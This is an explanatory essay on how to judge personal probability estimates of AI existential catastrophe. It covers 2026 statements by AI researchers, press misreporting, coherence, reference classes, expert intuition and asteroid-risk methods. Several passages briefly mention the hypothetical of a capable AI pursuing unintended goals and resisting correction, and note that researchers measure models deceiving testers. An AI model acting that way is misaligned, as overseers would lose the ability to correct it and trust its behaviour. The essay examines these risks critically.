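# Judging intuitive probability estimates of existential risk from AI

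## What a "one in ten" estimate of AI catastrophe claims

Some AI researchers, company heads, forecasters and members of the public put a number on the chance that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future, an outcome usually called an existential catastrophe. A person's estimate of that chance is informally called their p(doom), a term that L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, traces to a Boston programmer in 2009. According to *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of such numbers, the term began as an inside joke and reached a wider public in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. In the autumn of 2026, debate focused on one value, ten per cent.

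### Who said what in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) contain no probability.

The probability came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about self-improving systems leading to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of "extinction (or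 similarly bad outcomes)" within the next few years but gave no number.

Several press accounts soon misreported this. L'Express attributed the estimate to Coxon and gave it as a flat 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, dropping Hubinger's "greater than". Hubinger gave only a lower bound, so someone who thinks the chance is 60% could have written the same post. CNN's wire report, which Scripps News carried as *‘Gambling with our lives’*, put his figure at under 10%, apparently misreading the ">" sign. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted his post correctly but then moved his deadline from 2036 to 2030, which is roughly Coxon's date. Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, correctly attributed the figure to Hubinger and pointed out that Anthropic has not adopted it.

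The next day the BBC programme Newsnight put the claim to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he answered, but he added, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, as NDTV reported in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* These remarks seem to conflict a little, since someone who can't sensibly estimate a risk would seem unable to rule out 1%. On a charitable reading, Hinton thinks the evidence excludes some numbers but doesn't support any one in particular.

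### What kind of number it is

People use the word "probability" for several different things. One is a frequency, which comes from counting. In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation.

A physical chance belongs to an object or a process. An atom of a radioactive element has an even chance of decaying within its half-life, whether or not anybody is watching. Physicists estimate that chance by counting decays, but the observed frequency can differ from the chance, just as a fair coin can land heads three times in a row.

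A subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. Two people can assign different probabilities to the same event without either making a mistake. If a card lies face down and only one of them has glimpsed that it is red, they should assign different probabilities to its being a heart, even though its suit is already fixed.

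Every p(doom) is a subjective probability. There is no frequency to report, because we know of no case in which AI wiped out the species that built it. The world in its present state may have some physical chance of ending that way, but nobody can measure it, and a stated number is at best a guess at it. When Hubinger writes ">10%", he means that he expects the event more strongly than he would expect to draw the one red ball from a bag of ten.

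The Cosmos Institute goes too far in concluding from this that a p(doom) is not a statement about the world at all. The number measures a person's confidence in a claim about the world, and facts can show that this confidence is misplaced. Someone who has examined an ordinary die and still expects a six half the time has made a mistake, even though "half" only describes a state of mind. The essay is more convincing about how listeners interpret such numbers. When a well-known investment strategist says on television that the odds of AI destroying humanity are 50/50, viewers reasonably take the figure for a measurement. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, similarly complains that people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science, assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

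Hinton would not dispute much of that. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him telling CNN in August 2026 that anybody giving such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Critics and at least one famous proponent therefore agree that these numbers are guesses, but disagree about whether such guesses are worth having.

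Sceptics' own figures are not measurements either. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's estimate, saying "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", as Geo News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang himself had put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, according to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance*.

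### When two numbers are about the same thing

Published estimates run from Huang's zero to the 99.99% that Scribner attributes to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The gap comes partly from disagreement and partly from people answering different questions.

The most obvious thing for an estimate to specify is the outcome. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. An existential catastrophe is extinction or anything similarly permanent and severe. It would include a future in which everybody is alive but AI systems make every important decision and can never be removed from power. Forecasting researchers often ask instead about a global catastrophe, which in their studies means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If a plague killed a billion people in that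 time and societies then recovered, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

The outcome attached to Hinton's estimate varies between reports. In December 2024 The Guardian reported it as 10% to 20% for extinction within three decades, in a passage reproduced in Currier's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024). In 2025 TechSpot reported the same 10% to 20% for AI eventually taking control from humans, and a session summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) gives 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years. In September 2026 he again gave 10% to 20%, for "catastrophic harm", and called it a gut feeling, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Reporters' paraphrases may account for part of this, but the event and the deadline keep changing while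 the number stays about the same, which suggests that the number means little more than "serious".

Estimates of different outcomes can still sometimes be compared. If everybody dies, then more than 10% of humanity has died, so nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than the death of a tenth of the population over the same period. The Financial Times columnist Tim Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which AI systems do the forecasting. Those systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Hubinger's decade ends well before 2050, so anyone who accepts his "more than 10%" for everybody dying must also give more than 10% to a billion deaths by 2050. That contradicts the forecast, and clearer definitions would not remove the disagreement.

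An estimate also needs to state the cause of the catastrophe. Harford reports that the estimated chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, including nuclear war and pandemics, was 8.5% in the same exercise, so a reader who mixes up the two questions will overstate the risk from AI. Even "caused by AI" is ambiguous. Scribner describes two broad paths to disaster, in which people either use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. If a small group releases a virus that an AI system helped design, some estimators will attribute the deaths to AI and others to the group.

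The same estimate can also rest on different assumptions about whether the AI in question will be built. A contributor to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, proposes splitting p(doom) into the probability that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) is ever built, and the probability of doom if it is. Someone who gives 20% to the first and 50% to the second arrives at 10% overall, counting only doom that comes through such AI. So does someone who thinks general AI is practically certain and gives doom a 10% chance after it arrives. These two people would argue about different things and might want different policies.

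Another commenter in the thread brings up what people do about the risk. An estimate that assumes governments and companies continue as they are may be far higher than one that allows for effective worldwide regulation, and most people who publish figures don't say which they assumed. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. He doesn't say in his post whether his 10% allows for the possibility that warnings like his will change things.

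### The same ten per cent over different periods

Comparing probability estimates can be misleading if they have different time limits. For example, if the risk is the same every year and totals 10% over a decade, the chance of getting through all ten years is 90%. The chance of getting through one year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%.

If the same risk of 10% per decade continued for 75 years, roughly from today to 2100, humanity would have about a 45% chance of surviving the period (0.9 raised to the power 7.5) and a 55% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying 10% by 7.5 gives 75%, which is too high because the catastrophe can happen only once, and each decade's risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier decades.

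So a person who says "10% within a decade" is claiming a much higher yearly risk than a person who says "10% by 2100". At a constant rate, 10% over 75 years is about 0.14% a year, or 1.4% a decade, a little under a seventh of the first person's rate. Shendruk's slip from "the next decade" to "by 2030" similarly puts Hubinger's 10% into less than half the time, which more than doubles the yearly risk.

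Many people who worry about AI reject the assumption of a constant rate. They expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of AI more capable than humans. If that happens soon and goes well, the remaining risk might be small, so someone could coherently estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 and 12% by 2100. Estimates of 10% by 2036 and 5% by 2100 would be incoherent, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

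Risk can also be bunched late in the period. In Liron Shapira's interview *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, Helps, who makes the science channel Primer, gave three figures that could each be reported as his p(doom): 70% by 2100, 5% by 2040, and about 95% that AI would destroy humanity if it became able to. If the yearly risk stayed constant at the rate implied by the 5% figure, the total would reach only about a quarter by 2100. Helps's 70% is higher because he thinks AI will probably gain that ability this century, but not for a long time.

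### What an estimator may not know

An estimate like this draws on several kinds of knowledge that different people often hold. Asking whether someone is an expert, as people tend to do before trusting a number, is therefore too coarse a test.

Coxon learned from three years of building AI systems how developers train them, what they can do and how fast they are improving. Employees of the leading companies also see models before the public does, which is one reason VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, think it reckless to ignore these employees.

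Knowing the arguments about loss of control is different from knowing how to build AI systems. The arguments concern whether a very capable system would pursue goals its makers never intended, whether it would resist correction, and whether people would notice in time. A philosopher who has never trained a model can know them thoroughly, and an engineer can spend a career making training runs cheaper without studying them. The arguments also involve fields outside computer science. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* summarises an objection from Marcus, an AI critic, that most of the insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect extinction to come. Someone who thinks an engineered virus is the most likely route to extinction is partly making a claim about virology.

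Skill in probability judgement, finally, means turning mixed evidence into a number that is neither too bold nor too timid. People can practise it on elections or football without knowing anything about AI, and technical work on AI does not teach it. According to Harford, Tetlock realised early in his research that many expert forecasters are extremely vague and rarely held to account. Hubinger's job is good evidence that he knows how AI systems are made and has thought hard about losing control of them, but it is no evidence either way about his skill with probabilities. Gold is in effect complaining that the public credits Hubinger with that skill anyway.

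Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI companies are generally more worried. They may know more. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were already concerned about safety, so seniority and worry would go together there even if nobody had learned anything since.

A reader who cannot explain how a language model works can still notice that an estimate has no time frame. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he is not an expert, because he does not know how worried he should be.

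### Why people give numbers at all

Coxon's "could kill us all" is consistent with a chance of one in a million or nine in ten. A number, even a bad one, is more specific and gives listeners a definite claim to dispute. Harford lists less flattering motives, including making conversation, grabbing attention and building a reputation. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI suspect the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations, and of inviting regulation that would benefit them as incumbents.

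Hinton told The Guardian in October 2026 that you would not get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. This argument does not depend on a precise number. Most people would also stay off the bus at 3%, so it would still hold if Hinton's estimate were too high by a factor of three, though not by a factor of a hundred thousand.

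Gowers uses such an estimate in a way that requires much more precision. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. People dispute whether governments or donors should act on such calculations. This one depends on a change that small in a probability that Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate sensibly, though he thinks 10% is not unreasonable.

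## What theory requires of a reasonable subjective probability

Hinton had no extinctions to count when he accepted 10% and rejected 1%, so he must have relied on some standard other than frequency. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about such standards for about a century, and nearly all of them accept at least that a person's probabilities should be consistent with one another.

### Bets that lose either way

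Suppose a forecaster gives human extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and humanity's survival to that date a 95% chance. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 105%. Betting on these probabilities would guarantee a loss. A person who gives an event a 10% chance should think ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. The forecaster should therefore be willing to pay ten cents for a ticket on extinction and 95 cents for a ticket on survival. A bookmaker who sold both would collect $1.05 and owe one dollar whichever happened, so the forecaster would lose five cents either way.

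If the forecaster lowers the 95% to 85%, the bookmaker can profit by buying the tickets instead. The forecaster now thinks 95 cents is a fair price for the pair, sells them, and is certain to owe a dollar. Only probabilities that add up to exactly 100% avoid both losses.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, came up with this argument independently. Ramsey probably found it first, but de Finetti published first, in 1930. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose overall. A person's probabilities are called coherent if they obey the rules of probability theory, which protects the person against such bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show by it and whether anyone can make the argument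 work.

Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but the sceptic can pay the worrier now and get back a larger sum if the world is still here at an agreed date. The Dutch book argument needn't depend on anybody placing a bet, though. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, David Christensen compares someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q", which is a plain contradiction, with someone who believes P more strongly than "P or Q". He suggests that the second person is making much the same kind of mistake. On this view, betting losses only reveal a fault that is already in the forecaster's beliefs. A forecaster who regards a set of prices as fair when they can't all be fair has that fault even if they never gamble.

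Suppose someone is asked how likely it is that AI kills everyone by 2100 and says 10%. A week later, asked about human extinction from any cause by 2100, the same person thinks of asteroids and plagues and says 6%. Each answer may sound sensible, but together they are incoherent, because every case of extinction by AI is also a case of extinction. Consider two tickets, one that pays a dollar if AI kills everyone by 2100 and one that pays a dollar if anything does. A bookmaker can sell this person the first for ten cents and buy the second from them for six. If AI kills everyone, the dollar they win covers the dollar they owe, and if humanity survives, both tickets are worthless, so they lose four cents either way. If a plague kills everyone, they lose those four cents and also owe a dollar.

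Experts make such mistakes too. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, review studies in which the probabilities that professional restaurant managers gave for the causes of a restaurant's failure did not add up, and physicians misunderstood how the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer relates to the overall probability of cancer. People can make a mistake similar to the physicians' in arguments about AI. Justin Helps's 95% applies only if AI becomes able to destroy humanity, and anyone who overlooks this condition will think that it contradicts his 5% by 2040.

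### Why coherence is not enough

Coherence is a weak test. A person passes it whether they give AI extinction a probability of 0.001%, 10% or 90%, as long as they give the remainder to everything else. The Cosmos Institute essay treats coherence as the only requirement on a subjective probability, and concludes that no observation could settle a dispute between someone at 50% and someone at 95%. If coherence were the only requirement, the essay would be right that we can learn nothing from such numbers except what their owners think.

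Being more careful about coherence does not necessarily make estimates more accurate either. Analysts often break a hard question into easier ones and multiply the answers. For example, few people can guess the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards, but most can work out 4/52 for the first ace and 3/51 for the second, and the product is about 0.45%. This method guarantees that the parts and the whole agree, but Wright and colleagues found little evidence that it also improves forecasts. In one of their experiments, the researchers calculated probabilities from people's component judgements, and these matched how often the events occurred no more closely than the same people's direct guesses did. If the parts are biased, multiplying them can make the bias worse. So an estimate of 10% reached by multiplying 20% by 50% is not necessarily better than a direct guess of 10%.

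Most defenders of subjective probability therefore also ask that a person's number fit the evidence. The usual rule, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is to multiply the odds you gave before seeing the evidence by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose some discovery about AI systems is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not. A person at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 2 to 9, or about 18%. A person at 90% goes to about 95%, and a person at 0.001% goes to 0.002%. The last person would need fourteen independent discoveries of the same strength to get past 10%.

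Under Bayes' rule, a person who starts with a probability of exactly zero will never revise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The investor Marc Andreessen's estimate of zero, which the Cosmos Institute reports, is coherent, although the Institute's essay calls it a "logical impossibility". But someone who meant it literally and followed Bayes' rule would have to ignore every warning sign that could ever turn up.

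Coherence is a more demanding test when people give more than one probability, and a critic can apply it without waiting to see whether extinction happens. Suppose a woman puts the probability of extinction from AI at 10% and also thinks it 80% likely that AI will cause a long national blackout within five years. Her 10% has to be the average of what she would believe after a blackout and what she would believe without one, weighted 80 to 20. Even if she would drop to zero without a blackout, she can't go above 12.5% after one, because 80% of 12.5% is already 10%. If the blackout happens and she raises her estimate to 40%, then either she never really thought the blackout 80% likely or her 10% was wrong.

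Researchers can measure how often a model deceives its testers. But to update a probability of extinction on that result, someone has to judge how much more common such deception would be in worlds where AI causes extinction than in worlds where it doesn't, and nobody has a sample of such worlds to compare. This is a large part of why two people can read the same experiment and change their estimates by different amounts, or in opposite directions.

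### Starting from ignorance

If the starting point matters so much, a rule for choosing it would be useful. The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference, under which you give possibilities equal probabilities if you have no reason to expect one more than another. It works well for cards. The probability of drawing an ace is 4/52 because shuffling makes the 52 cards interchangeable, and that fact about the pack justifies treating them alike.

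Applied to AI, the principle of indifference can give very different probabilities from the same facts, depending on how someone divides up the possible outcomes. If the possibilities are "doom" and "no doom", doom gets 50%. If they are existential catastrophe, great prosperity, moderate change and a long stall in AI progress, doom gets 25%. Someone could reasonably split catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control, which makes two of five outcomes bad and raises the probability of doom to 40%. A person who accepted both the 50% and the 25% would also be incoherent. They would be willing to buy a ticket that pays $1 in the event of doom for 50 cents and sell it back for 25, losing 25 cents whatever happens.

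The principle of indifference gives worse results if the question covers a single year. "Doom this year or not" would also get 50%, and at that rate humanity would have about one chance in a thousand of surviving a decade. Nobody believes this, because we aren't ignorant in the way the principle requires. We know that the world hasn't ended in any past year, and that AI systems change from year to year, which makes that record less reassuring. The principle can't use either fact or weigh one against the other. Somebody who defends 50% on the grounds that nobody knows is therefore misdescribing their ignorance and treating their choice of a two-way split as neutral.

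### Which past cases count

Known frequencies seem to be a firmer guide. If you know how often something happens in cases of a certain kind, and you know nothing else relevant, your credence should match that frequency. A Londoner in 1662 who knew only that a baby had been born in the city should therefore have put its chance of dying young at Graunt's 36%.

Usually we know more than that, and then we have to decide which cases to count. Suppose that 85% of fifty-year-old men live to seventy, as do 70% of those who smoke and 93% of those who run marathons. Peter is fifty, smokes and runs marathons, so he belongs to all three reference classes, and each gives a different answer. Smokers who run marathons resemble him more closely, but there may be only a dozen in the records. Adding details such as his diet and his grandparents' ages at death makes the class more like Peter but smaller, and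 soon he is its only member and we have no known outcomes to count.

Philosophers once treated the reference class problem as a difficulty only for those who define probability as frequency. Alan Hájek's 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* argues that it affects every informative account of probability. An event can be classified in many ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Those who rely on the principle of indifference meet the problem when they choose how to divide up the possibilities, as in the 50% and 25% answers above. Those who think of probability as a physical tendency have to say which features of the set-up produce it. A subjectivist can avoid the problem by accepting any coherent credence. Hájek replies that this doesn't explain why anyone should let such credences guide their reasoning or decisions, and he calls such accounts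 "no-theory" theories. If the subjectivist adds that credences should respect known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies, and the problem returns.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as relative to some description. "The probability that Peter reaches seventy" is then an incomplete phrase, like "the distance to Paris", while "the probability that he reaches seventy, given that he smokes" is complete. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell Peter which description to use when he plans his pension. A later article, *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), accepts the diagnosis. It responds to the philosopher Fuller, who wanted to solve the problem by reading probabilities about individuals as credences. The article objects that this only moves the problem, because we still have to work out which objective considerations should constrain those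 credences.

The Cosmos Institute essay uses Hájek's argument to criticize p(doom). It points out that extinction by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or something without precedent in the history of intelligence, and that there is no principled way to choose between them. That is fair, but the argument applies equally to Peter, and insurers sell policies to people like him every day, so it can't show by itself that a probability for a one-off event is worthless.

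Insurers have an advantage over AI forecasters. They make thousands of predictions at once and can check whether these hold up as a group, even if they never find out what Peter's "real" chance was. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently when people make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Humanity's extinction is an individual case. Its candidate reference classes also give estimates that differ far more than those for Peter. A class of past inventions contains no human extinctions, while a class of species that met a cleverer competitor contains quite a few extinct ones. People have nevertheless tried to build estimates for AI from such classes, and those attempts need judging on their details.

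### When a hunch counts as evidence

With no agreed frequency and no neutral starting point, people rely on judgement, much of it intuitive. They may have reasons for thinking the risk serious, but when asked why they said 10% and not 3%, they usually have to say that 10% felt right. Such a feeling is sometimes excellent evidence. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

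That example comes from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career studying how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition works well. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Following the psychologist Herbert Simon, they describe skilled intuition as recognition: something in the situation calls up a pattern stored in memory, and the pattern provides the answer. This requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice in it with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

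An experienced fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, but a trader's feeling about a share price doesn't, because if public information reliably predicted the price, other traders would already have acted on it. Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasting, like share picking, takes place in an environment of close to "zero validity". They rely on Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting political events many years ahead. As a thought experiment, they imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, which would have made the twentieth century very different in ways nobody can specify.

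Nobody, including AI engineers, has ever had feedback on a prediction of human extinction. AI engineers do get plenty of feedback on other things, such as whether a training run will fail, and their hunches about those are worth listening to. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the rule among professionals. For example, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will prosper but not whether its shares are underpriced, and auditors can be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Professionals get prompt confirmation of their short-term judgements but slow, ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones, and Kahneman thinks this makes them overconfident about the long term. AI researchers seem to be in much the same position.

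People who train models have experience that still matters for parts of the question. They have seen many models pursue something their makers didn't intend, and have found out quickly whether a fix worked. Their sense of how hard such behaviour is to correct comes from something like the practice and feedback that train a fire commander's intuition. An argument for extinction also depends on what a far more capable system would do and whether governments would act in time, and nobody has had practice judging either.

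Wright and colleagues reach a similar result by asking whether a field is "learnable", meaning that it offers enough data and feedback for people to improve with experience. Conditions are excellent for American weather forecasters, who make predictions constantly, practise putting numbers on their uncertainty and soon find out whether it rained. For some kinds of weather, their subjective probabilities beat the statistical methods of the time. Exposure alone isn't enough, though. Blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands a week were no better calibrated than lay people about how often certain hands come up, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention.

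Wright and colleagues also asked life insurance underwriters and students to estimate how often various causes kill people. Both groups ranked the causes fairly well but overestimated the frequencies. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters', though the underwriters were better at saying how many times more deadly one hazard was than another. Wright and colleagues suggest that underwriters learn little from results because the results come so late, since a bad decision may only become apparent when a customer dies in the twentieth year of a policy. The study covered ordinary causes of death, on which there is plenty of data. For major nuclear accidents, they add, there may be no feedback at all, and we shouldn't assume that professionals judge such risks better than the public. In fields where people can't learn from results, they advise making sure the judgements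 are coherent, because nothing else can be checked.

Warnings about AI have a further problem with feedback, because they can affect what happens. Wright and colleagues borrow the example of a waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly, gives them poor service, and then finds that he was right. A warning about AI could instead prevent what it predicts. If governments act on it and nothing terrible happens, the people who issued it won't learn whether they were mistaken or successful. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

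Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is accurate. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood each of them well enough to predict how they would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt that he understood the candidates. He and Klein explain that confidence often comes from how well a story fits together, so thin, redundant evidence can be very convincing. Both "machines always turn out to be tools" and "a superior intelligence always wins" are coherent stories, so either could make someone confident about AI risk on little evidence.

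People also answer easier questions than the ones they are asked. When told that Julie could read fluently at four and asked to guess her final university grades, most people choose grades as impressive as her early reading, though the two are only weakly related. Someone asked for the probability of extinction may similarly be reporting how frightened they are on a scale from 0 to 100. That would explain why Hinton's number stayed the same while the outcome and deadline attached to it changed.

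Kahneman and Klein say that an unskilled intuition isn't necessarily wrong. Their conditions are for deciding when to trust an intuition because of who has it. Those conditions apply to intuition, whereas much of the case for and against AI risk consists of arguments that anyone can examine step by step. When someone gives their reasons and then picks a number by feel, we can judge both the reasons and the number.

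### A defensible number and a well-held one

Suppose Anna and Ben both say there is a 70% chance of rain. Anna has just read the forecast, from a service whose 70% days turn out wet about 70% of the time. Ben says 70% every morning. Their figure is equally defensible, because the available evidence supports it, but only Anna holds it on adequate grounds. If we had seen the forecast, it would be silly to dismiss Ben's figure, but it would also be silly to rely on it if he were our only source.

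People can also have adequate grounds for a probability that the full evidence doesn't support. Someone who read CNN's garbled version of Hubinger's figure might sensibly have lowered their own estimate a little, since they had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Arguments about p(doom) often confuse these two questions. If an engineer has no special skill at predicting extinction, that is a reason not to take the engineer's word for 10%, but not a reason to think the risk is 1%, since the critic has no special skill at predicting survival. Likewise, a good argument for taking 10% seriously doesn't show that a celebrity was reasonable to pick 10% because everyone else was saying it. To find out how well someone holds an estimate, we can ask what would change it and whether it has ever changed. If it stays the same when the deadline shifts from thirty years to ten, they probably don't hold it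 well, whether or not the evidence supports it.

The Cosmos Institute goes further and claims that no p(doom) can be well held. It calls such numbers "Gettier probabilities", after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who described justified beliefs that are true only by luck. The essay argues that if a researcher's estimate of 15% equaled the real risk, the match would be accidental, because no method connects the estimate to the world.

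This is right about Ben and many other people who post their numbers online, but as a claim about everybody, it conflicts with the essay's praise for AI researchers who "formed strong priors about scaling laws" (regularities in how models improve as their builders add data and computing power) and bet on them before the evidence was in. The essay's explanation is that those bets were testable and turned out to be right. But later success can't give the researchers good reasons they lacked when they placed the bets. If they had good reasons then, a credence can be reasonable before anyone has tested it. Testing gives the rest of us a way to find out who had good reasons and who got lucky, which we will never have for extinction.

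### Whether to have a number at all

Defenders of numerical estimates often answer that we have no choice but to use them. Ramsey and de Finetti linked probability to betting, and every decision made under uncertainty is a kind of bet. Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of extinction by AI. It counts extinction as a loss of $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of the world's economic output and surely too low. The rule is then worth its cost if the risk is above 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A minister who accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below that. Refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid this assumption, and it makes the assumption harder for others to challenge.

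The opposing tradition goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the odds can be calculated, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where we understand the situation too poorly to give odds at all. Followers of Ramsey and de Finetti usually reply that a person can always state a degree of belief, so the distinction disappears. The Cosmos Institute objects that being able to state a number doesn't make it informative, and gives the example of companies that put precise probabilities on unprecedented events because their spreadsheets require them. It also accuses users of p(doom) of inconsistency, because they call the figure a rough heuristic when challenged and then multiply it by eight billion lives. It argues that they should either stop multiplying or accept the standards that apply to serious estimates.

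That accusation is a good one, and the betting argument doesn't answer it. The minister's decision shows only whether the assumed risk is above or below 0.02%. It doesn't reveal a single number, let alone evidence for one. Some theorists would let people hold a range, called an imprecise probability, instead of a single number. The calculation also assumes that the rule would halve the risk, which is as much of a guess as the risk itself.

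But Knight's distinction doesn't remove the threshold. A government that declines to quantify its ignorance still has to decide whether to spend the $10 billion, and if it makes many such decisions by intuition, it may spend a fortune to reduce one danger slightly while ignoring a cheaper way to reduce another. How precise its estimate must be depends on the decision. On the figures above, someone who estimates 1% and someone who estimates 10% should both vote for the rule, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If the rule cost $2.5 trillion, the threshold would be 5%, and the government would need to know which of them was right.

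## Estimates built from past records and from models

Humanity has nothing like the records that insurers use for Peter. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* points out that extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. Scientists can still estimate the risk of some disasters nobody has seen, if they have a record of smaller events and a theory that connects them to larger ones. Asteroid impacts are the best example.

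### Extinction by asteroid

In *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, Salotti (2022) estimated how often an object about 100 kilometres across hits the Earth. He chose that size because the energy of such an impact could kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. Nobody has seen one happen, so he inferred the rate from things astronomers can count.

The Moon keeps its craters for billions of years, and their numbers fall along a regular curve as size increases. Researchers can extend that curve to craters 1,000 kilometres wide, about the size a 100-kilometre object would make. Salotti estimated between 0.03 and 0.37 giant impacts on Earth per billion years, depending on whose curve he used. He also used telescope counts of asteroids near the Earth. The curve fitted to those counts predicts five asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and astronomers know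 of four. Extended to 100 kilometres, it gives about 0.033 impacts per billion years, close to the lower crater figure. This agreement is reassuring because a mistake in counting craters would be unlikely to produce the same mistake in counting asteroids. The Moon's record is also useful because people would survive an enormous impact there and could count the crater.

Salotti estimated that about 1.5 giant comets are on orbits that cross Earth's, that each returns about every 165,000 years, and that each pass has a 2.4 in a billion chance of ending in a collision. Together, these estimates give a collision probability of about two in a trillion per century.

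Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, reports Salotti's odds for the next century as about 1 in 300 million. A billion years is ten million centuries, so this roughly matches a rate of 0.03 impacts per billion years. But that is the rate for an average century, and Salotti thinks the next one is much safer because no asteroid of that size is known to be near the Earth, and one would usually take millions of years to drift in.

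Stern contrasts this with the one in a million that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Most of that 300-fold gap has little to do with asteroid counts. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) uses Ord's impact figures and assumes that a ten-kilometre asteroid, roughly the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, might be enough to end humanity. Asteroids that big hit in about one century in 1.5 million. Astronomers have very probably found all of those near the Earth, and none is on course to hit us, which lowers the chance for the next century to about 1 in 150 million.

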